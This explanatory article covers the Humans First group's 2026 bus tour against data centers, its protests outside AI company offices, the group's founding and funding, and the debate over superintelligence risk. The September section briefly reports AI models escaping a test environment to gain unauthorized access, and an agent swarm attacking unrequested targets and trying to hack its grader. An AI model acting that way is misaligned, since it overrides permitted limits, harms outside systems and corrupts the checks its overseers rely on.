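# MAGA activists' protests outside AI data centers and labs in October 2026

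## MAGA, data centers and superintelligence: the background

In early October 2026, activists from the movement around President Donald Trump demonstrated outside the San Francisco-area offices of some of the biggest artificial intelligence companies. They belonged to Humans First, a conservative group that was finishing a five-week bus tour against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Trump himself wants more of these centers. Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* (2026), an Arabic-language report from the United Arab Emirates, describes Trump's base in its headline as opposing "superintelligence", but most of the demands it reports concern where data centers are built, their effect on power bills and whether neighbors get a say.

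### From the Tea Party to MAGA

MAGA stands for "Make America Great Again", the slogan of Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The term now refers to the movement around him, which includes voters, activists, broadcasters and politicians who share his hostility to immigration, free-trade deals and what they see as a self-serving elite. The movement has no membership list or governing body, so anybody can claim to speak for it, and outsiders can do little more than check that person's record.

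Part of the movement came out of the Tea Party, a wave of protests that began in early 2009, weeks after Barack Obama took office. The protesters, mostly conservatives, objected to the bank bailouts and government stimulus spending, and later to Obama's health insurance law. The name refers to the colonists who threw taxed tea into Boston Harbor in 1773. Amy Kremer, who now chairs Humans First, helped organize some of the earliest protests and later chaired the group behind the Tea Party Express, a series of national bus tours, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

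Kremer then turned to Trump, as much of the Tea Party did, and founded several organizations to support him. Through one of them, Women for America First, she helped obtain the permit for the Washington rally of January 6, 2021, after which a crowd attacked the Capitol. Kremer did not take part in the attack. She told the rally that the Tea Party had never gone away but had "morphed into something bigger and better", namely MAGA.

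Kremer has a stake in this history, and the connection between the Tea Party and Trump's movement is less direct than she suggests. The Tea Party's main target was government spending, while Trump ran on tariffs and on leaving Social Security and Medicare alone. Conservatives remain divided, and Transformer found that some free-market, pro-business conservatives regard Humans First as a radical group and dislike the class grievance in Kremer's politics. But the quarrel between ordinary conservatives and the people who run things did carry over. In June 2026, in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), Kremer said that the same "disconnect between the elites and the base" had reappeared in the fight over data centers. The bailouts of 2009 and the power lines of 2026 look alike to someone who thinks ordinary people are covering rich firms' costs. Parks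 (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, reported that the organizers of the bus tour made this argument at its launch, saying that residents subsidize wealthy corporations and have no voice in the matter.

### What a data center does, and what it needs

Older data centers store email, photographs and bank records. AI data centers hold many thousands of specialized chips that do the arithmetic behind chatbots and other AI systems. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

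The chips make AI models, which is called training, and then run them, which is called inference. A model is a very long list of numbers. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the computers run enormous quantities of text through the model, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly after each mistake. Later stages reward it for useful answers or finished tasks. During inference, the numbers stay fixed, and the chips use them to calculate an answer to each question somebody types. A single answer takes little computing, but millions of people ask questions every day, and some AI systems now work on one task for hours.

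Nobody can tell from the road whether a data center is training an AI model or running one for users. Much of the hardware can do either, so a campus may be used to train a new model in the spring and to answer users' questions in the summer.

Both jobs need land, power and usually water. Northern Virginia had 13 percent of the world's data centers in 2023, according to a government report cited in *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds* (Roytburg, 2025; "NIMBY" means "not in my back yard"). One proposed development there would cover 2,000 acres near the Civil War battlefield at Manassas. The consultancy Deloitte projects that data centers' demand for power will grow fivefold in a decade, to 176 gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating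 water. Designs that recirculate the water use less of it but often need more electricity. Where the grid cannot supply enough power, some operators run gas turbines on site, which cause much of the noise that neighbors complain about.

The dispute over bills is about how American utilities recover their costs. A utility that builds lines and power plants for one huge customer normally earns the money back through the rates that regulators let it charge. Unless regulators make that customer cover the expense, everyone's rates go up. Kerwin Olson, who runs an Indiana group called the Citizens Action Coalition, told Roytburg that households in the state paid 17.5 percent more for utilities in 2025 than a year earlier. That figure doesn't separate the effect of data centers from that of fuel prices and aging grids, which also raise bills. Indiana had passed a law that its backers presented as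 a way to make data centers pay most of their own costs. Olson, who opposes the projects, reads the first filing under that law as still leaving other customers with nearly 40 percent of those costs.

### Superintelligence and the companies that want it

Frontier labs are the firms that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Computers have beaten people at single tasks such as chess for decades, but no system is agreed to be superintelligent. News reports often use a looser definition. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which draws on two wire services, calls superintelligence the theoretical point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence.

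Some AI companies name superintelligence as a goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that the company was beginning to aim at it, and Meta named the AI division it set up that summer Meta Superintelligence Labs. Anthropic's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted twelve times in one of his essays. He means millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed. The datacenter in his metaphor is the same kind of building that people in Virginia and Indiana were trying to keep out of their counties.

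### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, and explained why on X. He had spent three years pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, as CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reported.

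That warning contains two claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly in quality. The first is about what the people building AI believe, and Coxon received support for it within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another research lead there, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both replies.

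The second claim is that these people are right, which a resignation cannot establish. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", even while urging Congress to take them seriously. Critics had a simpler explanation, that talk of godlike machines raises the value of the companies that make them and invites rules that would suit the firms already in the lead. The charge is weak against Coxon personally, because he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. That removes a motive for hype but is not evidence that his forecast is correct.

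People also had recent reasons to fear AI. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that models had broken out of a testing environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Jan Leike's very similar resignation message from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

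Lichtenberg thinks the difference arose because anger about data centers had prepared the audience. Three separate polling and tracking efforts found that public opinion shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition to data centers. The order of events fits this theory, but it would also fit others. Lichtenberg offers one alternative, that a belief can spread simply because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. In that case, the size of Coxon's audience is not much evidence of whether he was right.

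On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents had also tried to hack into the software that was grading them. Little damage resulted, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might take over the entire internet.

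The remedy had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

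Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He had thought little of calls for a pause in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would now give researchers time for real safety research, but that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

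Three rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed that the labs needed "to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts the endorsements and notes that the companies had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to keep competitors out. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,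 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

### Two complaints

Two grievances were circulating when the bus reached California, and they are easy to confuse because both are against the same companies.

The neighbors' complaints are about bills, water, land and consent, and don't depend on any view of where AI is going. By September most of the public agreed with them. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77 percent of respondents worried about rising electricity rates, and in two other polls at least 71 percent opposed a data center in their own area, making data centers less welcome than nuclear plants. Consent may matter as much as money. Olson told Roytburg about non-disclosure agreements, closed-door negotiations and local officials dining with tech consultants, which often left residents feeling that the decision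 had been made without consulting them.

The other grievance, Coxon's, is that companies are building machines that people may be unable to control. It would apply even if every data center made no noise, used no water and was far from anyone's home.

The two complaints can conflict. Many of the residents in Roytburg's December 2025 account doubted that AI was worth remaking a town for, because it seemed unproven or overhyped, while Coxon fears that it will work far too well. A developer that paid for its own power plant, recycled its water and won a county vote would have met most of the local objections, but it would have done nothing about the fear of superintelligence. A slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed would not stop the turbines already running near residents' homes.

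The objections to data centers and to superintelligence share a sense that somebody else has already decided. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* quotes the broadcaster Tucker Carlson raising both on a podcast. He asked why the industry kept telling him about the bad things AI would do, called it inevitable, and then told him that "I can't have electricity or water because the machines need it".

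Humans First had launched its "Data Center Revolt" by August 20, nearly three weeks before Coxon resigned, so the September alarm cannot be the reason the tour focused on data centers. But the group's interest in the dangers of AI itself predated the tour. It began the year trying to build a popular movement for AI safety and took up data centers later.

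## The bus tour and the San Francisco demonstrations

The bus left Texas on Saturday, September 12, 2026, according to *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*, KSL's report on a later stop in Utah. Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown the same day. Kylie Jane Kremer, Amy Kremer's daughter and a senior adviser to Humans First, helped lead the trip. In July, on a day of protest that the group had called, opponents of data centers held 142 demonstrations in 42 states, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. The bus tour instead took the same organizers from town to town.

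The trip was awkward for Republicans because its organizer, Amy Kremer, is a Georgia committeewoman on the Republican National Committee, which runs the national party. Two days before the trip began, Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, reported that Kremer held party office and that the route ran through states that would matter in the November midterm elections. Candidates in close races already had to choose between Trump, who wants the data centers built, and voters who increasingly do not, and now a party official was organizing rallies against the centers in their states.

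### How far and how long

Published figures for the tour differ. Al Bayan reports more than 8,000 miles and more than 35 stops in five weeks. *National ‘Data Center Revolt’ bus tour stops in Imperial* (Niebla, 2026), a local television report from the far south of California, gives 35 cities, 27 states and more than 7,500 miles. The distances are compatible, since both are minimums and the bus still had about 600 miles to drive to San Francisco when Niebla's report came out on October 2.

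The five-week figure is harder to accept. Al Bayan's article went online before dawn on October 6, California time, so the last stops happened by October 5, 23 days after the start date in KSL's report. Humans First had announced the campaign by August 20, so the longer figure may include events before the bus set out, or it may come from an early plan that people kept repeating. KSL's version is more specific because it includes a running count, with Brigham City as the 29th stop on September 30. That averages three stops every two days, which is demanding but possible if most of the stops were short.

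None of these numbers measures support, since the bus would cover the same distance regardless of turnout. A tour does reliably produce local news coverage. In Springfield's weekly paper, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln* (Raju, 2026) contrasted the visit to Lincoln, Illinois, a small city north of Springfield, with Trump's repeated defense of data centers. There is a fuller record of what the organizers did at their stops in Utah and southern California.

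### Brigham City, Utah

Brigham City is the seat of Box Elder County in northern Utah, where O'Leary Digital wants to build a large data center. Kevin O'Leary, an investor best known as a judge on the television show *Shark Tank*, is the main person behind the proposal. The project was still in development when the bus arrived, and many residents already publicly opposed it. Kylie Kremer posed for a photograph with a cardboard cutout of O'Leary.

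Her message was mostly encouragement. She told KSL that many of the places where developers want to build are very small and don't have the money to fight. She wanted people there to know that others had fought and that "it's not over until it's over". She said opponents elsewhere were "still finding technicalities to sue on", and that voters were removing county commissioners at elections or recalling them before their terms ended.

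Cathy Latham, who directs Humans First in Texas and was traveling with the bus, had joined because she was worried about artificial intelligence itself. In Brigham City, though, she talked about the public's part in planning data centers. "We want the people to have a say," she said. The group's press release had drawn attention to the backlash against the Box Elder plan, but she did not discuss the plan's details, which is understandable for someone who is in a different town almost every day. As a result, much of what she said in Utah would have applied equally well in Illinois.

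Kylie Kremer objected to developers forcing data centers on communities without local input. "We're not anti-AI," she told KSL, adding that the group was not against technology in general or even data centers. The people on the tour wanted more "guardrails" on AI, or rules to keep the technology from running out of control, but said they were not trying to stop all data centers or freeze AI.

The protesters also complained about tax breaks. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. The chips often cost more than the building, and owners replace them every few years, so an exemption can keep saving a company money long after the construction jobs end.

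Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of the developer, O'Leary Digital, responded with a conciliatory statement that said "we agree that public sentiment matters". He pointed to parts of the proposal that the company had designed to address local objections. He also asked for a discussion based on facts, and said that misinformation about the project had led to threats of violence against ranchers, landowners, county commissioners and people connected with the project. He did not accuse Humans First of making the threats or spreading the misinformation.

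Palandjian and Latham could agree easily because neither had defined a "say". It could mean a public hearing, which developers in most counties already have to go through, or residents' power to vote a project down, which would give developers much more to lose. Kremer's praise for lawsuits and recalls implies that she wants people to be able to stop a project, whereas Palandjian spoke of making the county proud of one that the company still intends to build.

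### Imperial, California

The bus reached Imperial, a desert city near the Mexican border, on Friday, October 2. Organizers called the stop in the city's Eager Park historic because the opponents had won there.

According to Niebla, a developer from Huntington Beach had proposed a data center of nearly a million square feet on county land, next to a neighborhood called Victoria Ranch. At full load it would draw 330 megawatts, about as much electricity as 270,000 average American homes use, in a county of about 180,000 people. Residents formed a group called NIMBY Imperial, adopting a label usually meant as an insult, and collected more than 3,400 signatures.

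The county's Board of Supervisors approved the project anyway in April, by four votes to one. The City of Imperial and the Sierra Club, a national environmental organization, then sued over the project's environmental impacts. By June the county had unanimously adopted a moratorium on the construction of new data centers. On September 9 a judge found that the county had broken the law by exempting the project from a required environmental review. The decision in effect threw out the approval, and the developer said it would appeal.

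Humans First can't take credit for the ruling, which came three days before the bus left Texas, and Kylie Kremer did not claim credit for it. "We have been watching from afar what the local residents have been doing here," she said. The judge found that the county had skipped a review, but did not find that the project would fail one. Even if the ruling survives the appeal, a developer that satisfies the review could seek another vote once the moratorium ends.

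The case also supports local control less clearly than it seemed to at the park. The county board, which is itself local government, voted for the data center. A judge overturned that vote by enforcing a review requirement, after a neighboring city and a national organization sued. Business groups and many conservatives in California have complained for decades that almost anybody can use environmental review lawsuits to hold up almost anything. If local control means that the county decides, Imperial would have had its data center. Humans First evidently takes it to mean control by the people who live closest, which doesn't settle who should prevail when those people disagree with their elected board.

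One reasonable answer is that residents can only hold a board to account if they know what it is approving, and a review is one way to find out. On that view, the court restored the conditions for a local decision and left the decision itself for later. But this is an argument for better procedure, and it doesn't help a resident who has read the whole review and still doesn't want the building.

### Outside the company offices

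From Imperial the bus went north and made its final stops between October 3 and October 5, outside offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The first two days were a weekend, so few employees would have been there to see the bus unless it came on Monday.

Al Bayan has the fullest account of the stops, but the article gives no crowd size or street address, does not describe the signs, and quotes nobody from the five companies. It is not enough evidence to establish whether the demonstrations were large or tiny.

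It is unclear whether every stop was in San Francisco. Al Bayan places the whole demonstration there and refers to both headquarters and offices. Two of the companies have their headquarters in the city. Anthropic's is on Howard Street (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*), and OpenAI's is in Mission Bay, where protesters from another group gathered in July before marching on Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). Meta, Google and Nvidia have their headquarters 30 to 45 miles south, in Menlo Park, Mountain View and Santa Clara. So either the bus visited smaller offices in San Francisco or some of the stops were outside the city.

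Al Bayan also describes the protest as taking place in front of AI data centers, but every Bay Area stop it names is an office. After visiting proposed data center sites in Utah and southern California, the organizers had now gone to the people who create the demand for those buildings. The engineers who train a model at OpenAI may never see the machines they use, which can be a thousand miles away, near other people's homes.

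The choice of companies is weak evidence about the group's aims. The marchers in July, who belonged to a different campaign, went to three frontier labs. Humans First added Meta, which runs many data centers for its social networks as well as for AI, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that go into such centers. Nvidia is an obvious target for somebody who objects to the whole building boom, but an odd one for somebody whose main worry is how OpenAI trains its next model, even though training depends on the chips. Amazon and Microsoft would have been at least as obvious, but their headquarters are near Seattle, and the list may reflect which companies the bus could reach in a day or two.

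The Kremers repeated the tour's message there. According to Al Bayan, Amy Kremer said the trip was meant to confront tech barons who assume they can build billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure whatever the residents want. She said that giving communities a part in planning was at the heart of American values. Kylie Kremer repeated that the group was not hostile to technology or to AI as such, and said she wanted the expansion to benefit the communities that host the buildings instead of burdening them. Al Bayan paraphrases both women in Arabic, so their English wording may have been sharper or milder, but the substance matches what Kylie Kremer had told KSL the week before, which is some reason to trust the paraphrase.

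Her emphasis on benefits shifts the argument slightly, from consent to who bears the burdens and who gains. A company can address complaints about burdens with money, for example by paying for new power lines or funding a school. But residents who feel they were never asked for their consent may see the same money as a bribe.

The group ended the tour by promising to keep mobilizing the public and to carry local complaints to lawmakers. It did not call for the companies to stop their research, unlike protesters at a separate rally outside OpenAI's headquarters later that month. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes that rally as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development and for more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

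### The 13-point charter

Humans First also had a 13-point charter. Al Bayan reports that the charter's main themes are the protection of citizens' rights, local control over where and how data centers are built, and opposition to using the centers for unconstitutional surveillance. It does not quote the individual points.

Local control connects most easily with the rest of the group's material. On a test version of its data center page from June 2026, Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium on data centers, supporting instead the right of Americans to protect their own community and state. The position is consistent, because a national ban and a secret deal to build a data center can both overrule what a town wants. It also lets the group avoid calling for a national ban, which Trump and most Republicans in Congress would find much harder to forgive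 than a county's zoning vote.

The same page includes a complaint about "backroom deals, NDAs, and shell companies". Olson also complained about NDAs, or non-disclosure agreements. Typically, a developer buys land through a new company with an unfamiliar name and asks local officials to sign an agreement not to reveal who is behind it. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for this, since landowners raise their prices when they learn that a giant company needs their land, and competitors would like to know where it plans to build. But officials may then negotiate for months over water, roads and taxes before their constituents hear about the project, and the main terms may already be settled by the first public hearing. A rule requiring disclosure before negotiations began would address this complaint directly, though it would put the developer at some disadvantage, and people could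 support it without having an opinion about AI.

The surveillance theme is different. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, and the cost of surveillance has protected them too. An agency can record a million phone calls, but until recently it needed many clerks to listen to them. AI can transcribe and search recordings cheaply, and the computers that do it sit in data centers. Local control is still a poor way to limit surveillance. A county that turns down a data center does not stop agencies from renting computers in another county, and a zoning board cannot check what the computers in a finished building are doing. Limits on surveillance have to come from Congress, state legislatures or the courts. That may be one reason an organization devoted to local decisions promised to take its case to lawmakers too.

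### The panel in Berkeley

During the trip, Amy Kremer joined a panel with AI specialists in Berkeley. Al Bayan reports that she rejected the idea that AI systems could acquire souls or consciousness. In her view, attempts to give machines human qualities reflected a spiritual emptiness in the digital lives of some developers.

Kremer was answering a view that some people in the industry take seriously. Philosophers usually call a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A conscious creature might feel pain, for instance, as well as react to damage. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on how a system processes information tend to accept that a computer could in principle be conscious. Others hold that consciousness requires a living body or a particular kind of brain, and many religious believers hold that only God can give a soul. Nobody has a test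 that would settle whether a machine is conscious. Anthropic, one of the companies on the bus's route, started a research program in 2025 on whether its models might have interests that deserve moral consideration.

Kremer's remark about developers doesn't bear on which of these views is correct, because someone with an empty spiritual life could still be right about machines. The position makes more sense as a claim about whose interests come first. If AI systems had souls, or feelings that counted morally, their interests might sometimes compete with those of people. A group called Humans First has an obvious reason to reject that possibility from the start.

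Consciousness and superintelligence often come up together, but whether a system experiences anything is a separate question from how capable it is. A mouse presumably feels pain but can't play chess, and hardly anyone thinks that a chess program feels anything, even though it can beat every human alive. An AI system could likewise become capable enough to outwit its makers without having an inner life, and the danger that Coxon described would be no smaller. Kremer could therefore be entirely right about souls and still have good reason to fear what Anthropic and OpenAI are building. Her comments in Berkeley fit that position, but they are also consistent with the view that machines aren't conscious and the fear is overblown.

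### Was it a protest against superintelligence?

Al Bayan's headline mentions "superintelligence," but the article does not use the term when describing the group's demands or reporting what its leaders said. It discusses AI's risks to human survival as background to the protest, and attributes the warnings to former AI researchers rather than to anyone from the bus. It links the office stops to concerns about electricity prices and the spread of data centers into residential and rural areas.

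There is better evidence that the organizers cared about AI as well as data centers. Latham joined because of AI. The group asked for firmer rules on both AI development and construction, and Talcott described it as focused on AI's risks. Humans First told Axios in June that it was fighting for an "America First AI policy", which is a broader goal than keeping data centers off farmland.

Wanting rules for AI is a much weaker position than protesting against superintelligence. The June test page lists seven risks, in this order: mass surveillance, job loss, danger to children, danger to the group's values, economic disruption, national security and existential risk. The first six could all happen with systems no more capable than those already on sale, and only the last is usually about superintelligence. The group may have changed the list before September, and the numbering may not be a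 ranking. But the list matches the speakers' topics in Utah and California and the themes of the charter.

The coverage may understate how much the organizers talked about AI itself. A reporter in Brigham City will tend to use quotations about the data center in Box Elder County. Residents who come to a park because of a nearby project are also likely to be less interested in a speech about AI systems that don't exist yet. The organizers may have said more about those systems in Berkeley, where they shared a stage with specialists. Still, they called the tour the Data Center Revolt, and when journalists asked about its purpose, they talked about local consent.

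On its June page, Humans First links the dangers of AI to local data centers in a single sentence, saying the dangers are not abstract because companies are training the systems right now "in facilities your community didn't agree to host". This may be wrong about any particular building, since a data center near somebody's home may never train a model, but it is a clever way to recruit people. Residents who came about their electricity bills learn that the building next door could have something to do with surveillance or human extinction, and people already frightened of AI get a county meeting to attend.

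## How Humans First was founded and funded

Humans First was about five months old when it put up that page. Two employees of an AI safety nonprofit had incorporated the group in January 2026, and its founders had meant it for people of any party. Much of the public record of its beginnings comes from an August article in Transformer, which interviewed Kremer and several people around her. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has also given that nonprofit millions of dollars. Opponents of Humans First who looked into its incorporation also traced it to the nonprofit, so the basic story doesn't depend on Transformer alone, but Transformer's opinion of the group's critics deserves more caution.

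### Joe Allen and the Center for AI Safety

By May 2025, before the group existed, Joe Allen was using the phrase "Humans First" to sum up his position. Allen is a former concert rigger who became a technology writer and then an editor at *War Room*, the show hosted by Trump's former chief strategist, Steve Bannon. He objects above all to transhumanism, the belief that technology can and should take people beyond human biological limits. Around May 2025, he began thinking about a movement that could bring together *War Room*'s audience, disaffected liberals, and others who distrusted establishment accounts.

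Allen was an unlikely ally for AI safety researchers. He calls the pessimists among them "doomers", and he told Transformer that they had never convinced him AI would lead to collective ruin. He thought their warnings were exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on. He also objected to AI for reasons that would hold even if it posed no danger to human survival.

In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and policy work. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Allen says he, Hendrycks and Zhang began talking in the summer of 2025 about creating Humans First. He is the only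 source for this account of the talks, as CAIS did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked on special projects at CAIS, incorporated the group in California the following January. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, adds that they incorporated a companion lobbying organization two months later. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so nonprofits that want to change laws often set up a second organization to lobby, as CAIS has done. The companion organization suggests that the founders wanted to influence legislation from the start.

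### Why the recruiters wanted Kremer

The plan called for separate left-wing and right-wing coalitions, and CAIS needed somebody to lead the right-wing one. Its staff asked Brendan Steinhauser, among others, for suggestions. Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now runs another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer at the start of 2026. She had met Allen in December. Humans First says Tom Gaitens, one of its advisers, also helped recruit her.

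Kremer was a flight attendant before she went into politics. She and Jenny Beth Martin, a fellow Georgian, became known as the Tea Party's "founding mothers" (Mencimer, *Stars and Strife*, 2021). The two later feuded. Often with old Tea Party colleagues, Kremer went on to create organizations for Trump, including Great America PAC, Women for Trump and Women for America First. The White House invited her to the Oval Office in 2019, on the eve of Trump's State of the Union speech. After Trump lost the 2020 election, she used Women for America First to organize a bus tour contesting the result. The tour led to the January 6 rally.

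Kremer had therefore run campaigns like the "Data Center Revolt" several times before. Steinhauser told Transformer that he valued her ability to turn out large numbers of ordinary people and her skill with the media, a combination he thought rare.

Her loyalty to Trump also attracted the recruiters. Several of the investors and officials who had shaped his administration's AI policy wanted as few rules as possible. They could easily dismiss a safety researcher from San Francisco as a liberal, but would find it much harder to do that to Kremer, who had helped organize the January 6 rally. Kremer told Transformer, "I know the president can be moved on issues." The recruiters had reason to expect a Republican audience, too. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51 percent of Democrats.

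Kremer's record is also a liability. She was an early promoter of the false theory that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, and a leading denier of the 2020 election result. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, objected to the phrase "conspiracy theories" and said she had merely raised questions about the origins of COVID and voting irregularities, but he did not address the Obama theory in his statement. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry, told Transformer that nobody was better than Kremer at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes". Kremer did not storm the Capitol. Some progressives who opposed data centers also hesitated to protest alongside her organization.

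Kremer has given several reasons for getting involved. She told the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that stories about chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in. In the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a reprinted New York Times article, she blamed the "monster of social media" and the failure to regulate it. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which summarizes a Washington Post profile, traces her interest to hearing about data center protests in 2024. These reasons are compatible with each other and with Steinhauser's account of how she got the job. Still, she came to the organization through people who had already designed the project and wanted a conservative to lead half of it.

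### Two wings, then one

Humans First began posting on social media at the end of February. By the time a Spitfire News reporter attended a town hall in Manhattan in March, the group had held nine such meetings that month, starting in Florida. Kremer was director of conservative coalitions. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate advocate who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, ran the left coalition. Allen, who had left *War Room* after five years to help start the group, was a senior fellow.

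The two coalitions were already appealing to different people in different places. In Florida, Kremer led a group to the office of the state House speaker to demand that he pass Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. Among other things, the bill would have required parental permission for a child to have an account with a companion chatbot. In Manhattan, all three organizers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in a back corner. The organizers wanted politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and from those companies' large investors.

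NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* put the Manhattan audience at close to 75 and described it as ranging from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists. Spitfire's reporter counted more than fifty people and thought they leaned liberal, partly because some wore merchandise for Zohran Mamdani, the city's socialist mayor. A few people came because they were worried about electricity prices, but the campaign the organizers presented that night was about the industry's money in politics.

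A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the bipartisan version had sounded good in theory but "just wasn't going to work". She said the left and right used different vocabularies and worked in different ways. She told Transformer that supporters also had to trust the people running a movement, which was difficult when one half disliked Trump and the other half had not wanted Harris.

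Transformer reports that attacks on the group's origins also seem to have played a significant part in the change. Trump listened to some of the critics, and he tends to distrust organizations friendly with Democrats. The two explanations are compatible, since a conservative leader trying to reach the White House had good reason to find the left coalition a nuisance, whether or not its members were pleasant to work with.

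The new organization hired six advisers and staff members, many of them from MAGA politics. Barron had represented Trump's 2016 campaign in the media. Ken Mayo, a contractor hired to build coalitions, had directed field operations for Trump's campaign in the Florida primary. Gaitens had been a Trump delegate, and Sarah Makin had been a senior adviser to the president and vice president in Trump's first administration. Cathy Latham, the Texas director who later traveled with the bus, had signed a document falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

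Allen, who had supplied the idea, left over the split. He told Transformer that nonpartisanship might be a pipe dream, but that he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe". McCoy, who had led the left coalition, helped with the plan to turn it into a separate organization, but he had also left by August, when that work was still unfinished. Within months of the launch, the recruit brought in to lead the right coalition was in charge.

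The group's demands changed more slowly than its leadership. In May it published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to have the most powerful new AI models examined and approved before release. The letter had plenty of populist language, such as a complaint about "unelected elites" that Axios quoted, but AI safety groups routinely ask for government testing of frontier models. The group announced the national protest against data centers in June. This departed further from the original project than the change of label in April did, because a county can block a data center without doing anything about dangerous models.

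### The loan and the money behind it

Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organizers at the Manhattan meeting, told NBC News that CAIS had "incubated" Humans First, which usually means that an established nonprofit provides staff, legal help or money until a new one can run itself. He said CAIS had also made an initial loan, which the group would repay once it had raised donations from individuals. An organizer told Spitfire that CAIS had incubated the group but that it had since become independent. According to its website, Humans First has applied for 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for charities whose donors can deduct their gifts.

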